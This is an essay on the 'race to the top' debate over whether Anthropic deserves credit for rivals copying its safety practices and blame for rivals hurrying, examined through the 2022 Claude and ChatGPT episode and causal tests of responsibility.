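# Credit and blame for how rivals respond to a safety-focused AI developer

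## The "race to the top" claim and the charge against it

"Race to the top" is the claim that a leading artificial intelligence (AI) developer with good safety practices prompts or pressures its competitors to adopt them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the phrase for years to explain why people who regard advanced AI as dangerous should still build it. Some critics agree that Anthropic changes what its competitors do, but think that competitors who see it gaining on them move faster and take more risk. The dispute is partly about facts, such as who copied whom and who hurried, and partly about moral responsibility. If a developer takes credit when others copy its precautions, it seems that it should also take blame when others cut corners to keep up with it.

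### Why worried people build it

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. There are few frontier developers, largely because the systems cost so much to build. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

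The people who run these companies have said in public that their product could do enormous harm. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile of the company, Amodei told US senators in 2023 that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. Part of the difficulty is that engineers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour as a list of rules. They train a neural network, a vast web of adjustable numbers, on huge amounts of data, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers how the result will act. Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps faster than people can check them. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

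One argument for continuing to build the technology is that somebody will build it anyway, so it should be somebody careful. Coxon attributed a version of this to Anthropic's staff. As Fortune (2026) summarised Coxon's account, the staff expect every competitor to be less responsible than themselves, and conclude that very powerful AI is most likely to be built safely if they build it first. Amodei gave Perrigo a different reason. He said that the danger of these systems is an empirical question, which a company can settle only by building powerful systems and studying them.

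Neither answer requires anyone else to behave differently. A company could be the most careful builder, and learn the most about the risks, while its competitors carried on as before. The "race to the top" argument adds a claim about the competitors, and that claim raises the problem of credit and blame.

A *safety-focused entrant*, or *entrant*, is a developer that joins or stays in the competition to build advanced AI and gives safety as a main reason for doing so. A *rival* is another developer whose conduct may change because of the entrant. The entrant may prompt a rival to respond, but the rival chooses its response freely. A *safer response*, such as adopting a safety policy, lowers risk, and a *riskier response*, such as releasing a system sooner or testing it less, raises it.

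### How good practice is supposed to spread

Amodei explained the claim at length in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He called it Anthropic's "theory of change", meaning its account of how its actions are meant to produce the result it wants, and said the aim was to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example".

The entrant begins by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly and still compete. Competing matters as much as building responsibly, because rivals who watched a careful company go bankrupt would draw the opposite lesson. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo, "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Amodei, explaining to Perrigo why Anthropic had held Claude back in 2022, compared the industry to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players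 does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Amodei thinks the market similarly rewards AI companies that take risks and punishes careful ones, and he wants to change the incentives until the dilemma disappears.

The entrant also has to be at or near the frontier, presumably because a precaution proves little when the company taking it has nothing very powerful to sell, and because few people study the practices of a company that is falling behind.

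Other people then spread the practice to rival companies. Amodei's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside an AI model. One of Anthropic's early teams worked on this under Chris Olah, another co-founder, and for three or four years the work had no commercial use. Other companies took it up, some because the research inspired them, Amodei said, and some because they feared looking less responsible than a competitor. Interpretability also drew many recruits to Anthropic. Amodei would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic, and soon those companies had interpretability teams. Elsewhere he has also cited the regulatory environment and customers, whose views sometimes favour the safer supplier. Perrigo reports Amodei's hope that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of commitments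 tying more capable models to stronger precautions, would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually lead governments to make binding rules. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic published, a co-founder describes the same ambition for safety institutions generally, which is to build them at Anthropic first but make them "exportable".

The entrant loses its advantage when rivals imitate it. Amodei accepts this and says that Anthropic must then "invent some new thing", which others can copy in turn, so that good conduct becomes more important as the companies compete. He contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which companies compete to release products as quickly as possible regardless of the risks (Fortune, 2025).

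Amodei has also said that the mechanism works. He told Michael Froman in a public conversation (transcribed by The Singju Post) that Anthropic had "often caused the other companies to follow us", though not always, and that Anthropic sometimes followed them. He is an interested party, and he is describing other people's motives from the outside. But the claim has some support from a critic. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls that strategy "deeply flawed" and still lists in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices in ways that would not have happened without it.

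The "race to the top" claim depends on rivals watching the safety-focused entrant closely and caring about what it does. A company that starts an interpretability team because it fears losing recruits to the entrant will also notice when the entrant's models overtake its own.

### Amodei and Calvin, October 2026

The most detailed recent defence of the strategy came in an argument on X. Journalists had obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, and the company had responded to the resulting criticism. On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied two days later, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

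Calvin had drawn up nine items, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four concerned speed and scale:

- an in-house team to design chips
- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- heavy internal spending of computing power on accelerating AI research
- the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks

Two were about weakened commitments. Anthropic's revised scaling policy had dropped the company's unilateral promises to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk, and Anthropic had added a separate compliance framework that put no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. The rest were about what Anthropic had told the public and Congress. They included the draft bill itself, which would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

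Amodei answered Calvin's nine items with nine of his own, each a decision that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei estimated that this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also listed safeguards against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them, work for California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Two other items were a clash with the US Department of War and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei treated Calvin's four items about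 speed and scale as ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better.

Amodei replied in general terms that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top itself. The forces behind it, he wrote, are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Constantin reports this as the stronger claim that the strategy *only* works at the frontier. Amodei's wording leaves open whether an entrant could do some good from slightly behind. If it could, then going to the front is a choice it made to gain more influence, and it cannot say that the resulting pressure on rivals was necessary for it to have any influence at all.

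Both men listed things that Anthropic did. A decision that hurts a company's business is good evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices for safety, but poor evidence that any rival followed. Amodei even said in his reply that competitors sometimes use the strict biological safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic, which means that those rivals noticed the example and tried to profit by not following it.

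### The charge

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team there, and left in the late summer of 2026. That November, Zarkesh (2026) published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, which describes the company's founding premise as sincere and its leaders as altruistic. The letter praises the precedents Anthropic has set for safety and transparency, and its recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic deserves "a great deal of credit" for these decisions.

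Zarkesh then makes the charge, saying that they believe Anthropic has significantly accelerated the AI race in three ways. It pushed the frontier forward, sped up Chinese developers through distillation (training one company's model on the outputs of another's), and added competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus single-mindedly on recursive self-improvement. Distillation and competitive pressure depend on other companies' decisions, but Anthropic made its own advances, so it cannot escape responsibility for them by arguing that rivals were free to choose.

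Zarkesh also explains how well-meaning people might reach this position. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that reason can justify one compromise after another. By this account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw pushing ahead as desirable. The reasoning also gives the company a motive to think badly of its competitors, because its case for racing weakens the more trustworthy they seem.

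This is an insider's judgement, based partly on hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media, and not a measurement of how much faster OpenAI or Google moved. The letter's credit and criticism are consistent, because the credit is for Anthropic's own decisions and the criticism is mostly about their effects on the rest of the industry.

The worry predates the letter. In 2024, Perrigo reported that some critics thought Anthropic's frontier models heightened dangerous competitive pressures, whatever the value of its safety research. In Anthropic's filmed conversation, one co-founder recalls being reluctant to leave OpenAI, partly out of doubt that it was "good for the world to have more AI labs".

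Other critics published a statement in the same month as Zarkesh. *The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and a coalition of scientists, lawyers, philosophers and technologists. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They agree on little else; in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) found that they included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Their complaint is about Anthropic's own conduct and candour, so it would apply even if no rival had ever reacted to the company.

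The next day Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, went further into the ethics in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). Soares claims no confident view on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But Soares is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". Rivals' behaviour is a large part of those circumstances.

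Anthropic is the current example, but OpenAI took the same position earlier. A group that enters the field because it distrusts the leader can itself become a distrusted leader within a few years. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google, which then led the field. Amodei joined them in 2016, and in late 2020 he and six senior colleagues resigned to found Anthropic.

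### Causing, answering for, and deserving

Causing a rival's response is different from deserving credit or blame for it, though arguments like these easily slide from one claim to the other. A simple example helps to separate them. A restaurant opens opposite an older one. The newcomer keeps a spotless kitchen and displays its hygiene certificate in the window, so the older restaurant, afraid of losing customers, scrubs its own kitchen. The newcomer also stays open until two in the morning, and for the same reason the older restaurant makes its exhausted cooks work until three.

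If neither change would have happened without the newcomer, then it helped to *cause* both. This is a factual claim and implies no praise or criticism, just as an earthquake can cause a neighbour to repair a wall without deserving credit or blame for it.

Someone is *answerable* for an outcome when they owe an explanation of their part in it to anyone with a stake who asks. The newcomer's owner could probably foresee that long opening hours would put pressure on the place across the street, so the cooks there may fairly ask what justified them. Being answerable does not necessarily mean being at fault, because the owner may have a good explanation, perhaps that night-shift workers at the hospital had nowhere to eat.

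*Credit* and *blame* here are favourable and unfavourable moral assessments of an agent for an outcome. They depend on more than causation. If the newcomer cleaned its kitchen only because an inspector was due, it still helped to cause the older restaurant's clean kitchen, but it seems to deserve little credit for it. If the newcomer's owner knew that the older restaurant's cooks were close to collapse and stayed open late to drive it out of business, few people would excuse the owner on the grounds that the older restaurant set its own hours.

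The statements about Anthropic fall at different points on this scale. Amodei's remark that his company often caused others to follow it is a causal claim. He comes closer to claiming credit when he tells Calvin that he is "proud of our track record". The strategy he is defending is largely to change what rivals do, so the credit can hardly be limited to Anthropic's own conduct. Zarkesh's sentence about accelerating the race is also a causal claim. A reader can accept it and still think that Anthropic had a good enough reason, or that the blame belongs to the companies that chose to hurry.

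Separating these claims leaves two questions. If a developer claims credit for its rivals' safer responses, must it also accept blame for their riskier ones? And can rivals' freedom to choose relieve the developer of blame for the riskier responses without also removing its credit for the safer ones?

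## The argument for equal treatment, tested on Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

The *consistency argument* holds that a developer which claims credit for its rivals' safer responses cannot fall back on the rivals' free choice when somebody blames it for their riskier ones. Safety policies make a convenient example. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar documents, as Perrigo noted in 2024. Suppose that they did so because of Anthropic's example. Suppose also that one of them saw how good Claude had become and released a system months before it was ready. The argument then goes like this:

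1. The entrant claims credit for a rival's safer response.
2. The rival chose that response freely.
3. So a rival's free choice does not, by itself, cut the entrant off from what the rival does.
4. The rival's riskier response was just as free, and the entrant could foresee it just as well.
5. Nothing else about the two responses makes a relevant difference.
6. So the entrant is answerable for both.

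The argument applies only to an entrant that claims credit for its rivals' conduct. An entrant that never made that claim, or that withdraws it, is not inconsistent if it rejects blame. The argument requires only that the entrant claimed the credit, not that it deserved it. OpenAI might have written its policy anyway, in which case Anthropic's claim would be false. But by making the claim, Anthropic would still have accepted that a developer can get credit for what a rival freely chose to do.

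Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a free choice that comes between an act and its result *screens off* (removes or reduces) the first agent's responsibility. An entrant that claims credit for its rivals' policies has given up only the view that any free choice does this "by itself". It can still hold that a free choice does so only when some further condition is met, for instance when the person choosing does wrong.

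Executives who copy a safety policy and executives who bring forward a launch could both have decided otherwise. The company that hurried its launch may have had less freedom to refuse, because investors and customers were pressing it. If so, the entrant is less able to defend itself by saying that the rival chose freely.

### A lost defence, the same rule, the same amount

People draw both weaker and stronger conclusions from this argument. The weakest is that the entrant can no longer excuse itself just by saying that its rivals chose to hurry. This follows if the entrant claims credit for its rivals' good response and the rivals chose both responses freely, even if the two effects differ in many other ways. The entrant may still have other defences, but it has to give them.

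A stronger conclusion is that the same test applies to both effects, so if the entrant gets credit for the policies, it is also answerable for the hurry. This assumes that no other difference between the effects is relevant, but several might be. The entrant may have wanted rivals to copy its policies and only feared that they would hurry. The policies may have spread by example and the hurry by competitive pressure. People may reasonably require more to praise someone than to blame them. If any of these differences matters enough, the entrant can consistently treat the two effects differently even after dropping the appeal to free choice.

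The entrant can even accept the same test for credit and blame and still receive only the credit. Suppose the test is that people answer only for what they intend. Applied evenhandedly, it means the entrant gets credit for its rivals' policies, which it hoped for, but no blame for their hurry, which it didn't want. So a critic who wants to hold the entrant answerable for both has to defend a particular test as well as insist on using the same one.

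The last conclusion, that credit and blame are equal in size, does not follow, because none of the six steps is about quantity. A judge applies the same rule of negligence to a driver who dents a gatepost and one who breaks a cyclist's leg, but awards different damages. How much credit or blame an entrant deserves depends on factors such as how far each response changed the risk, how large a part the entrant played in it, and what the entrant would have had to give up to avoid it. An entrant might deserve a little praise for three rivals' safety policies and a great deal of blame for one rushed release, or the reverse. It is therefore a mistake to say that consistency obliges Anthropic to accept as much blame for the race as it claims credit for the policies, and Anthropic would make the same mistake if it replied that the two cancel out.

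### Four possible verdicts

There are four ways to judge an entrant whose rivals have responded in both directions:

- Both effects count. For this the responses must really be effects of the entrant's conduct, and the rival's free choice must screen off neither of them.
- Neither effect counts. This requires free choice to screen off whatever follows it, good or bad. Anthropic then answers for Anthropic's policy and OpenAI for OpenAI's.
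- Only the credit counts. Here the entrant needs a difference in its favour, such as its good intentions, and a reason to think that this difference removes the blame and does not merely lessen it.
- Only the blame counts. This needs a difference in the other direction. Perhaps praise demands more of an agent than blame does, or perhaps the rivals would have written safety policies anyway but would not have hurried.

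An entrant under criticism may find it safest to say that it deserves neither credit nor blame for how rivals respond. This gives up some praise but avoids the blame. But the entrant also offers the "race to the top" in advance as a reason to build the technology. If the prospect that rivals will choose to copy good practice is a reason to enter, the prospect that they will choose to cut corners is a reason to stay out. Even an entrant that disclaimed all responsibility for what rivals later did would have had to weigh both prospects when it decided whether to enter.

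The argument also applies to Anthropic's critics. Someone who blames Anthropic because its models made OpenAI hurry has already accepted that Anthropic can share responsibility for what OpenAI freely chose to do. That critic cannot then deny Anthropic credit for OpenAI's safety policy on the grounds that OpenAI's own people decided to write it, but can still argue that the policy lacks substance or that OpenAI was going to write it anyway. Critics who count only the reactions Anthropic provoked owe an explanation, as does a company that counts only the practices its rivals copied. CA23 follows the rule, condemning Anthropic's strategy but granting it some good influence on competitors.

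### Holding Claude back

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Releasing it could have made the company rich and famous. According to Perrigo, Amodei worried about the consequences, including a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems, and kept Claude in-house for further safety testing. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

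In 2024, Amodei tentatively defended Anthropic's decision to hold back its model. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut." He was firmer on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Another company then released its model and the race began anyway, he said, "but probably the world gained a few months". He added that the decision was very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

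Anthropic's earlier explanation was milder. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude to spring 2022 and says only that the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It also names competitive races as a danger and explains that Anthropic rarely publishes work on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress. The motive Amodei later described therefore fits what the company said in March 2023, although he stated it most plainly after ChatGPT had made the decision look either admirable or foolish.

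If we take Amodei at his word, releasing Claude would not have been an arms race in itself. A race would also have required OpenAI, Google and others to choose freely to rush out their own releases in response. If those free choices would have relieved Anthropic of responsibility for the race, then the risk of a race was no reason to hold Claude back, and Anthropic deserves no credit for avoiding one. It can claim that credit only if provoking its rivals would have counted against it.

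The race that releasing Claude might have started could have counted against Anthropic without making the release blameworthy. People earn credit for giving up things they were entitled to, like the passenger who gives a reserved seat to a stranger with a bad back. A defender of Anthropic could say that releasing Claude would have been permissible and that holding it back was generous. But it was generous because it spared the world a race that other companies would have chosen to run, so even this defense assumes that their choices matter to how one judges Anthropic.

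This version of the argument is harder to rebut than the one about safety policies. There, the entrant can reply that copying a policy and rushing a product are different responses that spread in different ways. Here, Anthropic claims credit for not making rivals hurry, and critics accuse it of making them hurry at other times. The good effect is the absence of the bad one, so most of the differences between setting an example and applying pressure no longer apply.

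Amodei can still say that the circumstances changed. On Kamath's podcast he described Anthropic's thinking after ChatGPT as "Okay, the arms race has kicked off", so the company could now release its own model. That is a claim about how much difference one more release makes once a race is under way, and it may be right. But it doesn't change the principle. If a later Claude did make rivals hurry, the consideration against a release in 2022 would apply to that release too.

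### How "Decoding Intentions" judged the two companies

In *Decoding Intentions*, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper in October 2023. It asks how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Because promises are easy to make, it looks at *costly signals*, statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. For instance, a company might make a public commitment, or spend money up front on testing facilities and be unable to recover it.

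Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the decision to hold Claude back as a signal with a delayed cost, the revenue Anthropic might later have earned. They thought the company's purpose was to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share afterwards. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their central sentence, in which they credit Anthropic with showing its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

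OpenAI came out worse in Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's assessment. It had published a *system card* with GPT-4 setting out the risks it had found. Researchers welcomed the card, but the three thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview, and other customers were already using the type of model it ran on. Competitors nonetheless tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews to avoid falling behind, and Google created a "green lane" to release products faster. The three thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

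*Decoding Intentions* applies one rule to both companies. It counts Google's decision to shorten its reviews against OpenAI, even though Google made that decision, and it counts in Anthropic's favour that Anthropic had not set off anything similar. It does not excuse OpenAI for having expected a quiet launch. This is only a partial precedent for the argument for equal treatment, because the paper is about what an observer may infer about a company's intentions from its conduct, and a launch can send a bad signal without anyone deserving blame for what followed.

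Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, which made the comparison highly contentious. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports that Toner said the paper enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that he then lied to other directors to try to remove her. According to The Decoder, Altman has called his approach ham-fisted but not manipulative.

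Imbrie, Daniels and Toner assumed that by keeping Claude off the market, Anthropic had kept it from influencing OpenAI's decisions. Later reporting gives some reason to doubt that.

### The rumour of a launch

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders heard rumours that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, and released ChatGPT to get in first. Anthropic was not planning such a launch. If Hao is right, Claude helped to start the race even though Anthropic was holding it back to avoid starting one.

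The New York Times had reported on the same events in February 2023, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Its sources said that in mid-November, OpenAI's staff got an unexpected order to release a chatbot within two weeks, and ChatGPT was out thirteen days later. They had been preparing GPT-4 for release in early 2023, along with a few chatbots to let people try it. Some executives worried that "rival companies might upstage them" before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback to improve the new one. This matches Hao's account of the date, the haste and the fear of being beaten. But the article refers to several rivals without naming them, and mentions Anthropic only near the end, as a company trying to raise $300 million.

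Other accounts emphasise different causes. Two members of the ChatGPT team told The Verge (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, 2024) that John Schulman had the deciding vote. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later left for Anthropic, pushed with Altman for an early release, and both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that Altman and colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to concentrate on more specialised products. They changed their minds when those products failed to catch on inside the company and when tools like Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had made the whole field take off.

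Executives who wanted feedback, believed in early release and had run out of better ideas might still have needed a scare to make them release ChatGPT within a fortnight. Of these reporters, only Hao names Anthropic as the cause, but people still working at OpenAI had little reason to volunteer that a much smaller competitor had rattled them. The rumour probably played a part, though nobody outside the company can say how large.

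The rumour can hardly have changed more than the date of ChatGPT's release. An OpenAI engineering leader says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* that work on what became ChatGPT began in the summer of 2022, and The Verge traces the idea to a December 2021 project. Without the rush, OpenAI would presumably have released a chatbot with GPT-4 early in 2023. If so, the rumour brought the race forward by a few months, about as long as Amodei thinks Anthropic's restraint had delayed it.

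OpenAI's decision was also about as free as corporate decisions get. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting on whether to release the tool at all, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. The executives did not consult OpenAI's board. Hetzner reports Toner's statement that the directors learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about not having heard of it. If a rival's free choice ever frees an entrant from credit or blame for the rival's response, it should do so here, because OpenAI's executives debated the release at length, bypassed their board, and acted on a false belief that Anthropic, as far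 as anyone has reported, did nothing to encourage.

### What Anthropic could foresee

Most people would judge Anthropic less harshly for the rumour than for an actual release. OpenAI's freedom to choose its response cannot explain the difference, since OpenAI would have been just as free to choose how to respond to a real launch. A better explanation is that Anthropic was less able to foresee the response to the rumour. According to Amodei, Anthropic expected that releasing Claude might start a race, and it acted on that expectation. It is much harder to predict that a rival will react to a launch nobody was planning. The consistency argument therefore depends on the premise that both responses were equally foreseeable, which may be false in this case.

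How false that is depends on how precisely someone must foresee a thing to be responsible for it. In the example of the two restaurants, the owner of the older one might hear a false rumour that the newcomer is about to start serving breakfast, and order the cooks in at six. The newcomer's owner could not have predicted that rumour, but could have predicted that a nervous neighbour would act on whatever they believed about the competition, true or not. A sign in the window saying "No breakfasts" would have cost very little.

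Anthropic was in a similar position, and word of Claude could get out. By Perrigo's figures, at least fourteen of Anthropic's early staff had come from OpenAI, and they presumably still had friends there. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*, a weak source, says that selected partners and researchers had access to the model in late 2022. Anthropic wrote the following March that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it published nothing, and that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It wrote this after ChatGPT's release, so it may have learned these concerns from that event rather than foreseen them. Still, its concern about demonstrations shows that by then it understood rivals could react to models it had built as well as to products it sold.

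Anthropic could have told OpenAI, or everyone, that no launch was coming. But announcing that it had a remarkable chatbot and would not release it would probably have made competitors want one, and OpenAI might not have believed it. CSET's paper warns that signals are noisy and that their audiences can misread them. The paper praises Anthropic's restraint as a costly signal, but if Hao's account is correct, OpenAI, the competitor that most needed to receive that signal, heard instead that a launch was coming.

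In an internal poll before the launch, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, The Verge reports. It passed a million within five days. Anthropic could hardly be expected to have predicted this better than the people who built ChatGPT. That affects how much blame anyone deserves for the race, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic owes an explanation of its part in it.

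If Anthropic does have a decision to explain, it is the decision to train Claude at all, because a model that did not exist would have started no rumours. A person can give Anthropic full credit for its later decision to keep Claude off the market and still question the earlier one. Anthropic could also claim only once to be surprised by how its rivals responded. By the time it released Claude 3 in March 2024, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public, everyone in the industry had seen Google declare a "code red" over a competitor's chatbot.

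## Would rivals have done the same anyway?

An entrant blamed for its rivals' haste can argue that they would have hurried without it, whether or not they chose freely. OpenAI was already working on a chatbot when it heard the rumour about Claude, and Google had reason to worry about OpenAI. Sometimes this defence will be true. But critics can also argue that rivals would have adopted safety policies without the entrant, because governments were asking for them too. If this kind of argument reduces the entrant's blame, it can also reduce its credit.

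### The but-for test

Lawyers use the but-for test to ask whether one party made a difference to what another did. Under this test, the entrant changed a rival's conduct if the rival would have acted differently without the entrant. The question is counterfactual because it concerns circumstances that never arose.

Amodei (2026) applies this standard to his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes Anthropic's founding idea as making AI less dangerous, across the whole industry, than it would have been without the company. That commits him to comparing the real world with one without Anthropic and counting every difference between the two, including any difference in the speed of AI development.

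It is hard to picture a world without Anthropic, because its founders would still have worked somewhere. Amodei's main example of a practice that spread from Anthropic is mechanistic interpretability. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he recalls that Chris Olah worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before the two of them left to start Anthropic. Had they stayed, OpenAI might have kept a strong interpretability team with no rival to copy, or it might have lost interest, as companies do with research that makes no money. Anthropic's credit looks larger when the comparison is with an Anthropic that never studied interpretability. That comparison is fair for judging its decision to fund the research, but not for judging the decision to found the company. A company that measures its bad influence against a world without it has to measure its good influence the same way.

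The answer also depends on how precisely one describes what the rival did. OpenAI would probably have published some kind of safety policy eventually, but it might not have published one in December 2023 that was built around tests for dangerous capabilities. Critics who want to deny Anthropic credit for such a policy will tend to use the vaguer description. Defenders who want to clear Anthropic of blame for rivals' haste will tend to be vague too, saying only that "companies compete."

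A worse problem, which philosophers call *overdetermination*, arises when several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. Suppose that on the same morning the older restaurant's owner sees the newcomer's hygiene certificate and opens a warning letter from the health inspector, then scrubs the kitchen. If either had been missing, the owner would still have cleaned because of the other, so by the but-for test neither made any difference. That account must be incomplete, because the owner did have a reason to clean.

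Legal theorists have a looser test for such cases, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. The certificate and the owner's fear of losing customers were enough together, but the fear alone was not, so the certificate counts as a cause. The letter counts for the same reason.

If the inspector's letter had arrived a week after the owner cleaned up, everyone would agree that the newcomer caused the cleanup, but the kitchen would have been clean only a week earlier than otherwise. Many claims about AI companies are likewise about timing, including the claim that Claude may have delayed or hastened the race by a few months in 2022.

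Both tests have some merit. The strict one suits an entrant that exists to make a difference, and the looser one suits ordinary judgements of wrongdoing. If two factories each dump enough waste to kill all the fish in a river, nobody excuses both on the grounds that either one alone would have killed them. An entrant cannot apply the strict test to its rivals' haste and the looser one to their safety policies, denying blame because there were other influences but taking credit as one influence among several, and critics cannot do the reverse.

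### "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"

Whether rivals would have done the same anyway can have a different answer for each of the two effects. The best causal argument for giving an entrant credit without blame relies on this difference, and it comes from Amodei's 2025 essay. He wrote that progress in AI is "inexorable", driven by forces too powerful to stop, but that people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the details of how they release them.

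If powerful AI will arrive on the same date whatever Anthropic does, then Anthropic cannot have brought that date forward, but it can still have changed how carefully companies develop the technology. Even by the strict test, it would deserve credit if it made them more careful, and no blame for how soon AI arrives.

Much of what critics call racing concerns how AI is released, not how soon it is developed. A company that launches a model before it has finished testing, or shortens its safety reviews to keep up, has changed the details of release, which Amodei lists among the things people can change. Google's "green lane" for faster product approval could be a bad idea even if it brought powerful AI no closer. So even if the pace of development is fixed, a new entrant can make the way it happens better or worse, and the argument that rivals would have done the same anyway protects the entrant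 only from blame for the timing.

Even if nobody can stop AI development, a developer may still be to blame for speeding it up. Amodei's essay treats the timing as open. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of the models, and recommends restricting chip exports to China partly because democracies could then "spend" some of a one- or two-year lead on getting interpretability right before they go further. This assumes that they can slow down.

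Since then he has been more direct. In the second pacing essay, Amodei admits "a real tension": the race to the top works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it believes it can affect its rivals' speed. Its fear of starting a race in 2022 made sense only if one company could affect the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an outside study of how quickly Anthropic's own research was speeding up. In 2026 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

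Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. A defender of Amodei can accept this and still argue that, while governments or all the leading companies acting together can change the pace, one company cannot do it by staying out. On this reading, when Amodei called progress inexorable in 2025, he meant that no single company could stop it, which is consistent with his later calls to slow down.

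The reply has good support. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing everyone. That September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but Anthropic could take only the first of his three steps by itself. The others needed agreement across the industry and then between governments. He also explained that he had thought little of a pause in 2023 because people could have learned little from the models of that time about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. He had therefore changed his mind partly about how useful a delay would be, as well as about who could bring one about.

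Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If one of them stopped, another would probably reach the same point soon.

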